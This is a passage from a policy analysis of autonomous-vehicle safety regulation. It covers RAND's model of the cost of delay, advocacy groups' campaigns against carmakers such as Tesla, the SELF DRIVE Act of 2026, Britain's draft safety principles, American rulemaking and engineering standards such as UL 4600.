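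In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled how many lives might be lost by delaying self-driving cars. Across 500 possible futures, they compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In one future, the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10 per cent safer, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and account for 80 per cent of US driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on near perfection, the cars arrive in 2040 and they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

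Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the full report's finding that the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term, and in every combination the researchers tried in the long term. The result is less surprising because the model assumes that the cars improve and people keep adopting them. RAND says the model doesn't predict either of these, but only calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions.

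The conclusion depends mainly on three assumptions:

- **Learning:** the researchers expected the cars to improve faster when more of them were on the road. If companies can learn as much from pilots and simulation, a strict rule costs less time.
- **Length of the delay:** the two futures above are 20 years apart. Waymo reached the strictest standard for serious injuries within ten years of the model's publication, without passing through mass sales at 10 per cent.
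- **Public reaction:** the lives saved assume that people accept the cars even when they kill. Kalra acknowledged that a backlash after a crash could bring the industry to a halt and cost the most lives of all, and said the right answer was probably somewhere between the two policies.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving company, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car. It said that neither he nor the companies had influenced the work. Kalra herself survived a collision with a tractor-trailer at 19.

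The framework's tenfold standard is equivalent to RAND's 90 per cent, and its fourfold pilot threshold to RAND's 75 per cent. But RAND compared selling the cars early with selling none until they met the standard, whereas Families for Safe Streets would allow supervised pilots in the meantime. Miller uses this difference to answer RAND, arguing that pilots save some lives directly, let companies learn, and give newer competitors a way to catch up with Waymo.

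That answer covers only part of the harm. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year. Suppose self-driving cars were ready to take over 1 per cent of those miles. Human drivers would kill about 363 people a year over that distance at the 2025 rate.

| How much safer the cars are | Deaths on those miles | Lives lost by waiting one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 327 | 36 |
| Twice as safe | 182 | 181 |
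| Four times | 91 | 272 |
| Ten times | 36 | 327 |

The framework's opponents have a weak case against delaying the barely safer car, because the delay would lead to few deaths. They have a much stronger case when the car is four times safer, which the rule would hold at pilot scale. A company that had cut deaths by three-quarters could not expand beyond the pilot until it had cut them by nine-tenths, and 272 deaths a year, less any the pilots prevented, would be a lot to accept for that last step. The ten-times-safer car would qualify in principle, but people would die while its manufacturer collected the miles to prove it.

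The stakes are smaller today because the fleets are small. Human drivers would kill one or two people over the distance Waymo drives in California in a year, about 133 million miles at its recent pace. Regulators can therefore insist on good evidence now with little loss of life, as long as they settle on a workable test before the fleets become large.

John Stossel argued in Reason in July 2026 that politicians who slow self-driving cars "have blood on their hands". His main target was a New York senator whose bill would require a human driver in every vehicle for hire, mostly to protect drivers' jobs. His argument is strong against that bill, which would require a driver no matter how safe the cars became. It is weaker against a rule that allows the cars once they pass a test. Stossel also dismissed the case of the child hit in Santa Monica, saying the child was uninjured, though the child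 had minor injuries.

Bereaved families have used the same reasoning. When KidsAndCars.org complained in June 2013 that four people died every week while the government delayed the camera rule, it was speaking for statistical victims, as RAND did four years later. But a camera shows the driver more and endangers almost nobody, while a self-driving car can kill people who would otherwise have lived. If cars that were 10 per cent safer cut deaths from 363 to 327, some of the 327 would be new victims, and their families would have a grievance that the lower total would not resolve.

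### Whether bereavement gives special authority

Families for Safe Streets brought in Koopman, Wansley and Miller for crash statistics, and its own counsel is a lawyer with a decade of work on street safety. Losing someone in a crash doesn't make a person right about the statistics, so the tenfold figure should be judged on the arguments for it, whoever proposes it. Bereaved people also disagree with one another. A father whose son died when a robotaxi failed to stop may want the cars off the road, while a mother whose son was hit by a drunk driver may want as many of them as possible.

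The families know things that engineers and officials tend to miss. Gulbransen knew from experience as a driver that a careful person checking the mirrors could still kill a toddler, and Auriemma could tell legislators the same. Families who have sued know how long compensation takes and which records go missing, and the proposals for a fund and for mandatory data come directly from that experience. KidsAndCars.org also did its own research, which it said a federal report had confirmed in 2009. Regulators can't use this knowledge to decide whether the right threshold is four or ten, but it is relevant to what the rules should cover.

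Bereaved parents' testimony can also distort priorities, because legislators respond more to a photograph of a two-year-old than to statistics. NHTSA estimated that the camera rule's annual costs would exceed its benefits by $150 million to $355 million, and that money might have done more good elsewhere. But small children can't lobby, and without the parents, the only organised groups involved would have favoured delay. Carmakers had the means to lobby for years, and officials missed a legal deadline by three years, acting only when a lawsuit forced them to.

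Bereaved families have a strong right to be heard because they can describe a harm that decision-makers would otherwise know only from statistics. That right does not include a veto, because other people's lives also depend on the decision, including those of people who will die in ordinary crashes if self-driving cars are delayed.

People who would die because safer self-driving cars were delayed have few disinterested advocates. Manufacturers argue loudly on their behalf but also make money from a faster launch, and researchers and columnists speak up for them only occasionally. Their closest advocate may be Families for Safe Streets. When the group began in 2014, there were no driverless taxis, and its founders had all lost people to human drivers. Safer cars might have saved their children, so the group has an unusual reason to want the technology soon as well as safe, and its policy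 does welcome the cars' potential to save lives. Still, its members will meet the families of people killed by robotaxis but not the families of people killed by a delay, because nobody can identify them.

Regulators could make up for some of this by publishing estimates before they require self-driving cars to be ten times safer than human drivers. A state could estimate how many people would die while cars that were four times safer remained in pilots, and how many the stricter standard would save later. The government made a similar estimate of the deaths that would result from delay in requiring rear cameras. Its figure was probably too high, but Public Citizen was able to cite it when criticizing the officials responsible.

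## How consumer and road-safety groups press manufacturers

Public Citizen could go to court over the rear-camera rule because its lawyers knew how to sue a government department. Established consumer and road-safety groups also have test tracks, ratings that car buyers read, and lobbyists who follow a bill from draft to vote. They can act before anyone dies, although they often act in response to a death. The success of each method depends largely on whether a manufacturer's customers want the same change as the group.

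### A braking test

In May 2018 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that buys and tests products, said it could not recommend the Tesla Model 3 because the car took too long to stop. Its testers drive at 60 mph, brake as hard as they can, let the brakes cool and do it again. The Model 3 stopped in about 130 feet the first time but could not repeat that. Its average was 152 feet, longer than a Ford F-150 pickup's. A second Model 3, borrowed from its owner, had the same problem.

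Tesla replied that its own tests had averaged a stopping distance of 133 feet. Elon Musk then said the anti-lock braking software needed recalibrating, and Tesla sent its cars an over-the-air update. Consumer Reports tested the car again, measured 133 feet and recommended it, nine days after the original review.

Nineteen feet (about 6 metres) matters a great deal to a person standing in the road, because a car that needs 152 feet to stop, slowing at a constant rate, is still travelling at about 21 mph where the updated car has stopped.

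This is the clearest case of outside pressure changing a design. Federal rules allowed a stopping distance of more than 200 feet from that speed, so regulators had no grounds to complain, and Musk publicly linked the update to the test. But the pressure met little resistance, because the fix was cheap and buyers wanted the car to stop quickly as much as pedestrians did.

### Grades for keeping drivers attentive

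Driver monitoring is harder to campaign for because many customers find it annoying. In April 2021 a Tesla crashed in Spring, Texas, killing two men, and the police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. Consumer Reports tested whether that was possible. On a closed track, its head of car testing, Jake Fisher, switched on Autopilot in a Model Y, hung a small weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, and slid across to the passenger seat. The car drove on without a warning. The test showed that Autopilot could not detect whether anyone was in the driver's seat, but it did not explain the crash, because the NTSB later concluded that the driver in Texas had been in his seat.

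Tesla began using its cabin camera for monitoring about five weeks later, but the test was only one of several pressures on the company that spring.

Starting with the 2022 model year, Consumer Reports then added points to the overall scores of cars whose driver-assistance systems adequately monitored the driver. At first, only cars from Ford and General Motors qualified. It planned to deduct points from later models that lacked good monitoring. This gives buyers who look only at the overall score a small reason to choose a car that is safer for other people.

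The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety graded 14 driver-assistance systems in March 2024. It gave 11 of them its lowest grade, "poor", including Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Two were "marginal", and one, on a Lexus, was "acceptable". To do well, a system had to detect when the driver wasn't watching the road or didn't have hands ready to steer, and to warn in at least two ways within 15 seconds. If the driver ignored the warnings, it had to slow the car and then stay off for the rest of the trip. At least one system did well in each category, which made it hard for manufacturers to argue that the standard was impossible to meet.

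The institute's older ratings have changed cars. When it introduced a new frontal crash test in 2012, only three of the first 11 luxury cars did well, and manufacturers redesigned their cars' structures. The institute later used a test to protect pedestrians as well as buyers. In 2022 it found that automatic braking cut pedestrian crashes by about a quarter overall but made no difference on unlit roads, so it began testing the systems in the dark. Only four of the first 23 cars earned the top grade. The institute then made good night-time performance a condition of its highest safety award. Carmakers like to advertise that award, so it can give them a reason to fix a danger that buyers don't face themselves.

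The evidence is much weaker for the driver-assistance grades. The institute graded Tesla software from before the December 2023 recall, in which NHTSA had already obtained stronger warnings. A poor grade also puts little pressure on a manufacturer if customers prefer a system that leaves them alone.

### The name "Autopilot"

The Center for Auto Safety, founded in 1970, and Consumer Watchdog, a California group, complained to the authorities about Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot". In May 2018 they asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, to investigate. They argued that the name led drivers to believe the car could drive itself, and cited people who had died using the system. They complained again in 2019 and also took the matter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers. The commission took no public action against the name.

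California's Department of Motor Vehicles was slow to act. It began a review in 2021 and in July 2022 accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla answered that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. After a hearing in 2025, an administrative judge found the marketing misleading and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. In December 2025 the department accepted the finding but gave Tesla time to comply. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

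The threat to sales in Tesla's largest American market directly caused it to drop the name. The groups had contributed earlier by bringing the complaint to officials and repeating it when the first agency did nothing. They plausibly influenced what the department looked into, but by 2021 crashes, press coverage and a state senator's questions had also drawn attention to the same names. Tesla also had a commercial reason to drop the name. In January 2026 it stopped including automated steering as a standard feature on new cars in North America, which encourages buyers to subscribe to Full Self-Driving.

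The result was also partial. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is still on sale, and a new label helps pedestrians only if it makes drivers pay more attention. But the complaint has spread beyond Tesla. A 2022 California law bars names that would make a reasonable person think a driver-assistance system is autonomous. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026) summarises a similar federal bill, the Know Before You Drive Act, which would make manufacturers and dealers explain a system's limits before the sale. A House subcommittee sent it forward by voice vote, according to the tracking site CongressDocket. A larger vehicle-safety bill that the full committee approved in May includes restrictions on advertising, according to *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*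 in the trade magazine Ratchet+Wrench.

### Sounds for quiet cars

Blind pedestrians listen to engines to judge when it is safe to cross. Hybrid and electric cars make little noise at low speed, because their tyres are quiet and their motors nearly silent. Members of the National Federation of the Blind, an organisation run by its blind members, began raising the problem in the 2000s, when few carmakers considered silence a defect.

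Research supported the groups' concerns. In 2008, Lawrence Rosenblum, a psychologist at the University of California, Riverside, played listeners recordings of slowly approaching cars. A hybrid had to come about 40 per cent closer than a petrol car before they could tell which direction it was coming from. NHTSA reported in 2009 that hybrids were about twice as likely as comparable petrol cars to hit a pedestrian in manoeuvres such as reversing, slowing down or leaving a parking space.

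The federation, the American Council of the Blind and the carmakers' two main trade associations then agreed on the wording of a law. Congress passed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act, which President Obama signed in January 2011. The act gave NHTSA three years to write a rule, and the agency took nearly six. The rule requires hybrid and electric cars to make a sound at speeds up to 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and manufacturers had to comply fully by March 2021. NHTSA estimated that the rule would prevent about 2,400 injuries a year at a cost of about $39 million a year.

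There is strong evidence that outside pressure produced this rule. No buyer would have paid extra for a noisier car, and blind people's organisations helped negotiate the law's text. Nissan had put a warning sound on its first Leaf in 2010, so some manufacturers might have acted anyway, but probably not all of them or to a common standard. The warning sound's low cost also helped, since agreement would have been much harder to reach over a sensor costing thousands of dollars.

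The rule still affects car design. In 2022 Tesla recalled about 579,000 cars because a feature that played music and other sounds outside the car could drown out the required warning sound. Waymo's driverless taxis are also electric, so blind people can hear them pull away from the kerb partly because of a campaign that began before the company existed.

### The tenets and the safety case

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a Washington lobbying group, has tried to shape the rules for driverless cars before Congress legislates. In November 2020 it and dozens of allied organisations published a set of tenets calling for binding minimum standards, including a "vision test" to prove that a car can detect and respond to other road users. The groups also wanted access for disabled people, public crash data, a ban on compulsory arbitration, and freedom for states and cities to regulate how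 the cars operate.

The House passed an early version of the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the bill and its Senate counterpart died the following year, when several Democratic senators and safety groups objected to the terms. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released a new draft in January 2026. If enacted, it would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

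The central requirement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car will not present an unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to explain how the car detects pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users, responds to school buses and obeys local traffic law. This overlaps considerably with the tenets' vision test. But the manufacturer chooses the test and the passing mark, and NHTSA sees the safety case only if the agency asks for it. The text contains nothing like the tenfold standard of Families for Safe Streets.

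### What the bill would stop states from doing

Under the bill as Latta introduced it on 5 February, a state or city could not do two things.

- **Ban the cars:** it could not prohibit a manufacturer, "in whole or in part", from selling automated vehicles or introducing them into interstate commerce if the manufacturer had developed a safety case.
- **Demand crash reports:** it could not require manufacturers to report serious crashes, such as any in which an automated car hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies would report these to a federal database instead.

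The bill's provision against state and local bans would almost certainly override a state law requiring a human driver in every vehicle, but its effect on narrower rules is unclear. If a city kept driverless cars off streets beside schools at drop-off time, it could argue that this was a traffic law, which the bill leaves to states and cities, while a manufacturer could argue that it was a partial ban.

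Under the rule on crash reports, California could no longer require its ten-day report for a serious collision, although it could apparently still ask about minor ones. State agencies would have access to the federal database, but federal confidentiality rules could limit what they publish.

Non-occupants would also benefit. Every manufacturer of automated vehicles would have to report its mileage each quarter for five years, so outsiders could start to compare crash rates between companies. But the database would contain only crashes, so it would omit the incidents in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses in Austin without hitting anyone.

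### The groups' case against it

Michael Brooks, the executive director of the Center for Auto Safety, told the House subcommittee on 13 January that the draft would let companies deploy cars commercially without telling the public or undergoing even a minimal federal safety evaluation (Brooks, 2026). Federal law normally displaces state law so that a national safety standard can work without conflict, but he argued that the draft would displace state law without any national standard for how the cars perform. A company would trigger this protection from state law merely by writing a safety case, he said.

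He also attacked the bill for covering only automation at Level 3 and above, although driver-assistance systems, at Level 2, have been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than the higher levels combined. That objection is hard to answer, because Joshua Brown and Naibel Benavides Leon both died in crashes involving Level 2 systems, and the bill would have changed nothing about either car.

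The day before the hearing, consumer and safety groups sent the subcommittee a letter headed *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026). Besides Brooks, the signatories included Joan Claybrook of Public Citizen, who once ran NHTSA, and Janette Fennell of Kids and Car Safety, which had campaigned for rear cameras. They compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". They also objected to a clause that made the software the legal driver, because a state cannot fine software or suspend its licence.

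Some of the letter overstates its case. It says the draft would prevent the police from even investigating a crash, but the draft's restriction was narrower and barred states from requiring crash data from manufacturers. It also says the draft mandated no federal safety regulations, but the draft ordered NHTSA to issue a rule by September 2027, though only one requiring the safety case. The groups were right that a company could satisfy such a rule without meeting any fixed level of safety.

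The letter's arguments about liability are stronger than they first appear, because the draft may protect fewer lawsuits than its wording suggests. It said that complying with the safety-case rules would not exempt a company from "liability at common law", but many claims over defective products or misleading advertising rest on state statutes. A manufacturer's lawyers could argue that the clause does not protect those claims, and a family might spend years in court before the question was settled.

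### How the text changed

The wording changed quickly after the groups complained, and in more than one direction. The table compares the January discussion draft, the bill that Latta introduced, and the replacement text that subcommittee chairman Gus Bilirakis offered a few days later.

| | Draft, 5 January | Bill, 5 February | Replacement, 8 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software counts as the driver | In brackets | Removed | Removed |
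| State powers the text expressly protects | None listed, apart from common-law liability and identical rules | Traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance, consumer and environmental law | The same, plus rules on operating vehicles that are unrelated to the automated system |
| Usual deadline for reporting a crash | 20 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| A police report alone makes a crash reportable | Yes | No | Yes |
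| Company reports whether the car was outside its operating domain | Yes | No | Yes |
| States may require reports of serious crashes | No | No | No |

The list of protected state powers closely follows the one in the groups' letter, where they had warned about traffic law, insurance, registration and inspections. That suggests influence, but the only evidence is the timing. States, car dealers, insurers and unions had their own reasons to want the same changes, and the bill also protects state rules on car sales and repairs. The "driver" clause was in brackets from the start, which usually means drafters have not settled on a provision. The deadline for reporting crashes became longer, which no safety group had asked for. The groups' strongest demand, an independent check on the cars before deployment, was not met.

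### The industry's case and the bill's position

The companies argue that one national standard would bring safer cars to more people sooner. Tesla said the bill would save American lives and help manufacturing, and Honda praised the idea of a single standard, as Briceno reported for Fox News. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for vehicle safety, blames inconsistent state laws for slowing adoption, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*.

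The argument for a single national standard has some merit. A car's braking software can't sensibly change at a state border, and the federal government already sets the standards for how vehicles perform. If driverless cars prevent most injuries, a state that bans them also leaves its pedestrians exposed to human drivers. But differing state laws have not stopped Waymo from operating in 15 cities, and the industry wants more than uniformity, which a strict national standard would provide just as a weak one would.

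The subcommittee approved the bill on 10 February by 12 votes to 11. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, though she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually. All the Democrats opposed it, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026).

The full committee then left it out of a package of 16 bills in May, and the fight over driverless cars went on. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026) does list the broader vehicle-safety bill, which passed by 48 votes to 1. Representative Gabe Evans, a former police officer, said that bill contained the Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act. As introduced, that measure would require automatic braking on certain new vehicles that works in different lighting and takes account of pedestrians'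 clothing and skin colour. Brooks had complained in January that carmakers kept pushing to delay the existing federal braking rule.

Legislation on driverless trucks moved faster. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve a federal framework for them as part of a $580 billion highway bill. In June Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, wrote that there was still no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act, but its backers hoped to attach it to the same package. By July the highway bill had been delayed until after the August recess, according to Ogozalek (2026), in *Graves*.

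Democrats won the House in November. Safety and transport groups want the new majority to abandon the highway bill, which they say would speed the rollout of untested automated vehicles. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transport committee, has refused to start over. Congress has not passed the SELF DRIVE Act, and any bill not enacted by early January will lapse. The groups have helped to delay the bill, though a delay is much easier to win than a new safety standard.

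### Whom the groups represent

Pedestrians did not elect any of these groups. Insurers help to fund Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety and sit on its board alongside consumer, medical and safety organisations. The group is open about this and calls itself an alliance. Insurers save money when fewer people crash, so their interests mostly match those of pedestrians on braking and driver monitoring. Their interest in driverless cars is more mixed, because far fewer crashes would eventually mean smaller premiums. Insurers also don't always side with injured people. An insurers' association, for example, supported Tesla's appeal in the Benavides case.

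Critics more often blame lawyers. In July 2026 the columnist Timothy Carney argued in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* that the biggest obstacle to safer cars is the industry that profits when crashes injure people. Injury lawyers gain from rules that keep claims in court, and about two-fifths of the groups' January letter is about arbitration, in which a private arbitrator, rather than a jury, decides a dispute. The signatories had already argued in the letter that companies design arbitration to escape scrutiny. They accept it when both sides choose it after a dispute has begun, and they point out that Congress protected car dealers from compulsory arbitration in 2002.

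Carney's explanation is too simple, because unions also resisted the bill, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported. Lawyers' motives also don't settle whether a safety case is a good substitute for a standard. But the criticism does identify a bias in the letter, which gives the most space to arbitration, a problem that mainly affects customers. Arbitration clauses bind passengers who accept a company's terms, not pedestrians who have never used its app. Only one signatory, the League of American Bicyclists, is by name an organisation of vulnerable road users, and no general pedestrians' organisation signed.

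The Dawn Project has a more obvious conflict of interest. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems to the car industry. In 2022 he began publishing videos of Teslas using Full Self-Driving to run over child-sized dummies. Tesla called the videos misleading and demanded that he take them down, and he responded by publishing more. O'Dowd says his concern is safety. Funding from a rival is a good reason to examine how he staged the tests, but independent testers can settle whether the software stops for a child.

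The effect of Dan O'Dowd's campaign against Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is doubtful. The campaign broadcast an advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2023, and Tesla recalled the software in more than 360,000 cars four days later, but NHTSA had already asked for the recall in January.

Other groups work with the manufacturers. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which a bereaved mother founded in 1980, and the National Safety Council have joined Waymo in public education campaigns. They reason that software doesn't drink, and Brooks himself says impairment plays a part in a third of fatal US crashes. But a group that works with a company may be slower to criticise it, and the company may use the group's name as evidence of safety. Consumer Reports avoids that problem by buying the cars it tests and refusing advertising, and describes itself as independent and nonpartisan in its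 *Letter to Senate Commerce Committee* (2026). But its members are mostly consumers, who are more likely to be choosing a car than complaining about one on their street.

The industry's allies have their own coalitions. In February, United for Autonomy (2026) wrote to the Senate to support a federal framework, in a letter that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade body, published. The day before, the National Federation of the Blind had also asked for national legislation on autonomous vehicles in its *Letter to Senate Commerce, Science, and Technology Committee leaders* (2026). The federation has its own reason to support the technology, independent of the companies, since a driverless taxi offers its members a freedom that owning a human-driven car cannot. It had also fought carmakers over silent engines, because its members have to cross the road.

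## How laws, standards and consultations admit outside parties

The safety groups that objected to the SELF DRIVE Act had no right to an answer from Congress. Some other procedures require a minister or regulator to consult road users before a self-driving car reaches the street, and a few require officials to reply. Manufacturers also follow engineering standards, some of which include instructions to consider the people their cars might hurt. How much a pedestrian gains depends on who has to respond to her and whether anyone checks that they do.

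### Britain's safety principles

Section 2 of Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to judge whether a car can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without the cars. While preparing the principles, the transport secretary must consult organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety.

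The government can't skip this step, because it can't authorise any self-driving car until both Houses of Parliament have approved the statement. But the minister chooses which organisations to consult and need not follow their advice. Parliament also has less control over later versions, since a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House votes against it.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* says that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), attributes the wording in the Act to a House of Lords amendment.

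The benchmark is a careful driver, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people over some distance, and drunk, distracted and speeding drivers cover a tenth of that distance but cause 60 of the injuries. The other drivers cause 40 injuries over the remaining nine-tenths, so they would cause about 44 over the whole distance. A car that injured 50 people over the same distance would be twice as safe as the average driver but less safe than a careful one.

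### What road users' groups asked for and got

The government asked for evidence on the principles between June and September 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. The Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026), lists 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers, seven trade bodies and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. Other respondents raised disabled people's concerns, for example by asking whether a car would recognise someone with a guide dog. The format may have put some groups off, because it had 39 questions and several asked whether respondents agreed with the department's "characterisation" of how officials might use a document that did not yet exist.

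*Automated vehicles* (2025), a response by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), treats careful human driving as a minimum standard for software that never gets tired. The charity wanted companies to report near misses and regulators to hear from pedestrians, cyclists and horse riders as well as passengers. It would also count it as a bad outcome if people stopped walking or cycling because the cars frightened them, though crash statistics would not record this.

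The British Motorcyclists Federation (2025) warned that developers might build cars that pass a specified test but fail in ordinary traffic, as happened with emissions testing. In an earlier consultation, Cycling UK (2022) asked for a stricter standard on streets that cars share with pedestrians and cyclists, including a requirement that the cars understand those people's hand signals and eye movements.

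The Department for Transport published the draft statement in a consultation paper on 17 June 2026. One of the statement's ten principles is that cars should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people. Another is that they should improve safety for everyone and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

The department had proposed a principle on equality and fairness before anybody replied, so the groups may not have won that second principle, though 85 per cent of the respondents who answered the question supported the idea. The word "disproportionate" also weakens the principle. If human drivers in a town injure ten pedestrians a year and self-driving cars would injure 11, an official could call the increase proportionate to the gains for everyone else.

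The draft also helps pedestrians with a principle that any company comparing its cars with human drivers should use British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published benchmark, an average of all drivers, would not be enough. The paper still relies on Waymo's results, and on insurance research that used Waymo's data, for its evidence that self-driving cars are safe, though it warns that these findings may not apply to other companies.

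The department refused to set a standard higher than careful and competent driving. It said that nobody had defined one, that a forthcoming UN regulation uses the same benchmark, and that extra requirements would delay the cars and their safety benefits. The first reason is weak, because respondents had suggested definitions, including one that would require cars to be ten times safer than human drivers, the figure Families for Safe Streets has proposed in the United States.

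The department had a better case for refusing a numerical target, because officials will authorise cars before they have driven enough miles in Britain to prove a low death rate. However, the Act also requires the minister to report every year on how the cars perform. A target could apply to those reports once the cars have driven enough miles, but the department has not proposed one.

Another request was for a principle that cars' decisions should be explainable. The department said other parts of the rules could deal with this better. The principle would have been most useful to bereaved families who want to know why a car did not brake.

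All ten principles are too general to settle the design decisions that determine who bears risk. For example, a car should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively". A company could claim its cars do this whether they brake at the first sign of a child or wait until they are surer. The Vehicle Certification Agency, which will authorise the cars, would have to decide whether both claims are right.

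The second consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). CIHT (2026), a professional body for highways and transport workers, asked for a measurable fall in deaths and serious injuries, and for explicit priority for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. ITS UK, a transport-technology association, supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), calling it a "strong and sensible foundation".

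Some outsiders have more direct access to government. PACTS held a roundtable on the draft in July with officials, companies, insurers and road-safety groups, and its deputy executive director, Margaret Winchcomb, sits on the government's expert advisory panel for automated vehicles. Pedestrians who belong to no organisation have to rely on people like her to raise their concerns.

Britain has also acted early on misleading names in car marketing. In 2025 ministers consulted on reserving certain marketing terms for cars the government has authorised as self-driving, and laid regulations before Parliament on 7 July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). By contrast, American safety groups waited nearly eight years for Tesla to drop "Autopilot" from its California marketing.

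### Public comment on American rules

In July 2026, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described plans for federal rules on how driverless cars behave. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency will start by asking the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" a car should have, with tests to measure them. It aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The plan followed several failures, including Waymo cars driving through construction zones at speed, which led to a recall and the suspension of freeway trips.

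Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone and explain its final decision. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that agencies must "consider and respond to significant comments". A comment is significant, roughly, if it raises a point that could change the rule. Anyone harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down if the agency ignored such a point.

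In the best-known precedent, the insurer State Farm sued NHTSA over its 1981 decision to scrap a rule that would have made carmakers fit airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The court sent the decision back without ordering airbags, and the government issued a new requirement the next year.

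NHTSA must answer commenters but does not have to agree with them. A thousand identical emails demanding safer cars raise one point and may get one paragraph in reply, while a cycling group that submits measurements of how closely the cars pass cyclists could force the agency to analyse them. This duty applies only once the agency proposes a rule. Before then, it can ask for ideas, as it plans to do for self-driving cars, and then drop the project. Campaigners for rear cameras needed an act of Congress and a lawsuit to make NHTSA finish its rule on them.

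The same procedure can remove protections. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, and Morrison wants to remove rules on mirrors too. Fire crews have an interest in these changes because they can't drive a car without pedals out of the way.

Morrison wants objective tests so that a manufacturer can "know with certainty" whether its car complies. Such tests would also let a company train its software to pass them, as British motorcyclists fear. Outsiders could help most by adding cases that engineers overlook, such as Jutta Treviranus's example of a wheelchair user who travels backwards.

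States run similar procedures. When California's motor vehicle department revised its regulations, the cycling organisation CalBike urged it, in *Comments on Draft Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2024), to prioritise the safety of people biking and walking.

### Engineering standards

Engineers also follow standards that committees write and companies mostly adopt by choice. The American safety organisation UL first published one of these, UL 4600, in 2020, with Phil Koopman as principal author. Under UL 4600, the developer of an autonomous vehicle has to build a safety case. The standard lists many hazards for the developer to address and has a section on interaction with people, including road users outside the vehicle. The developer has to analyse the risks to those people but doesn't generally have to talk to them. The standard also calls for an independent assessment, but an assessor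 who is independent of the design team doesn't necessarily represent road users.

IEEE 7000, a standard that an international engineers' association published in 2021, comes closer to requiring developers to consult the people affected. It covers the design of any system that raises ethical concerns. The developer identifies the people affected, including those who never use the system, and works out with stakeholders which values are at stake. It then ranks the values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace. For example, a pedestrian's interest in not being frightened might become a maximum speed for approaching someone at the kerb of a crosswalk. But the company decides whom to invite and need not publish the discussion.

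ISO 39003 (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization, is guidance on ethics and the safety of autonomous vehicles. It recommends considerations but sets no requirements, and it doesn't specify what a car should decide when people's interests conflict.

No American federal rule requires companies to follow any of these standards, so a manufacturer can ignore them or claim to follow them without showing outsiders the evidence. The UN regulation that Britain intends to align with would be stricter, because it requires a safety case and a safety management system, which a government authority would examine before approving the vehicle. If countries adopt it, it should take effect in early 2027.

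Industry respondents to the British consultations repeatedly asked the government not to add to the UN requirements. If ministers agree, road users' groups will be commenting on a British standard that UN negotiators in Geneva have largely settled.

### Public dialogues

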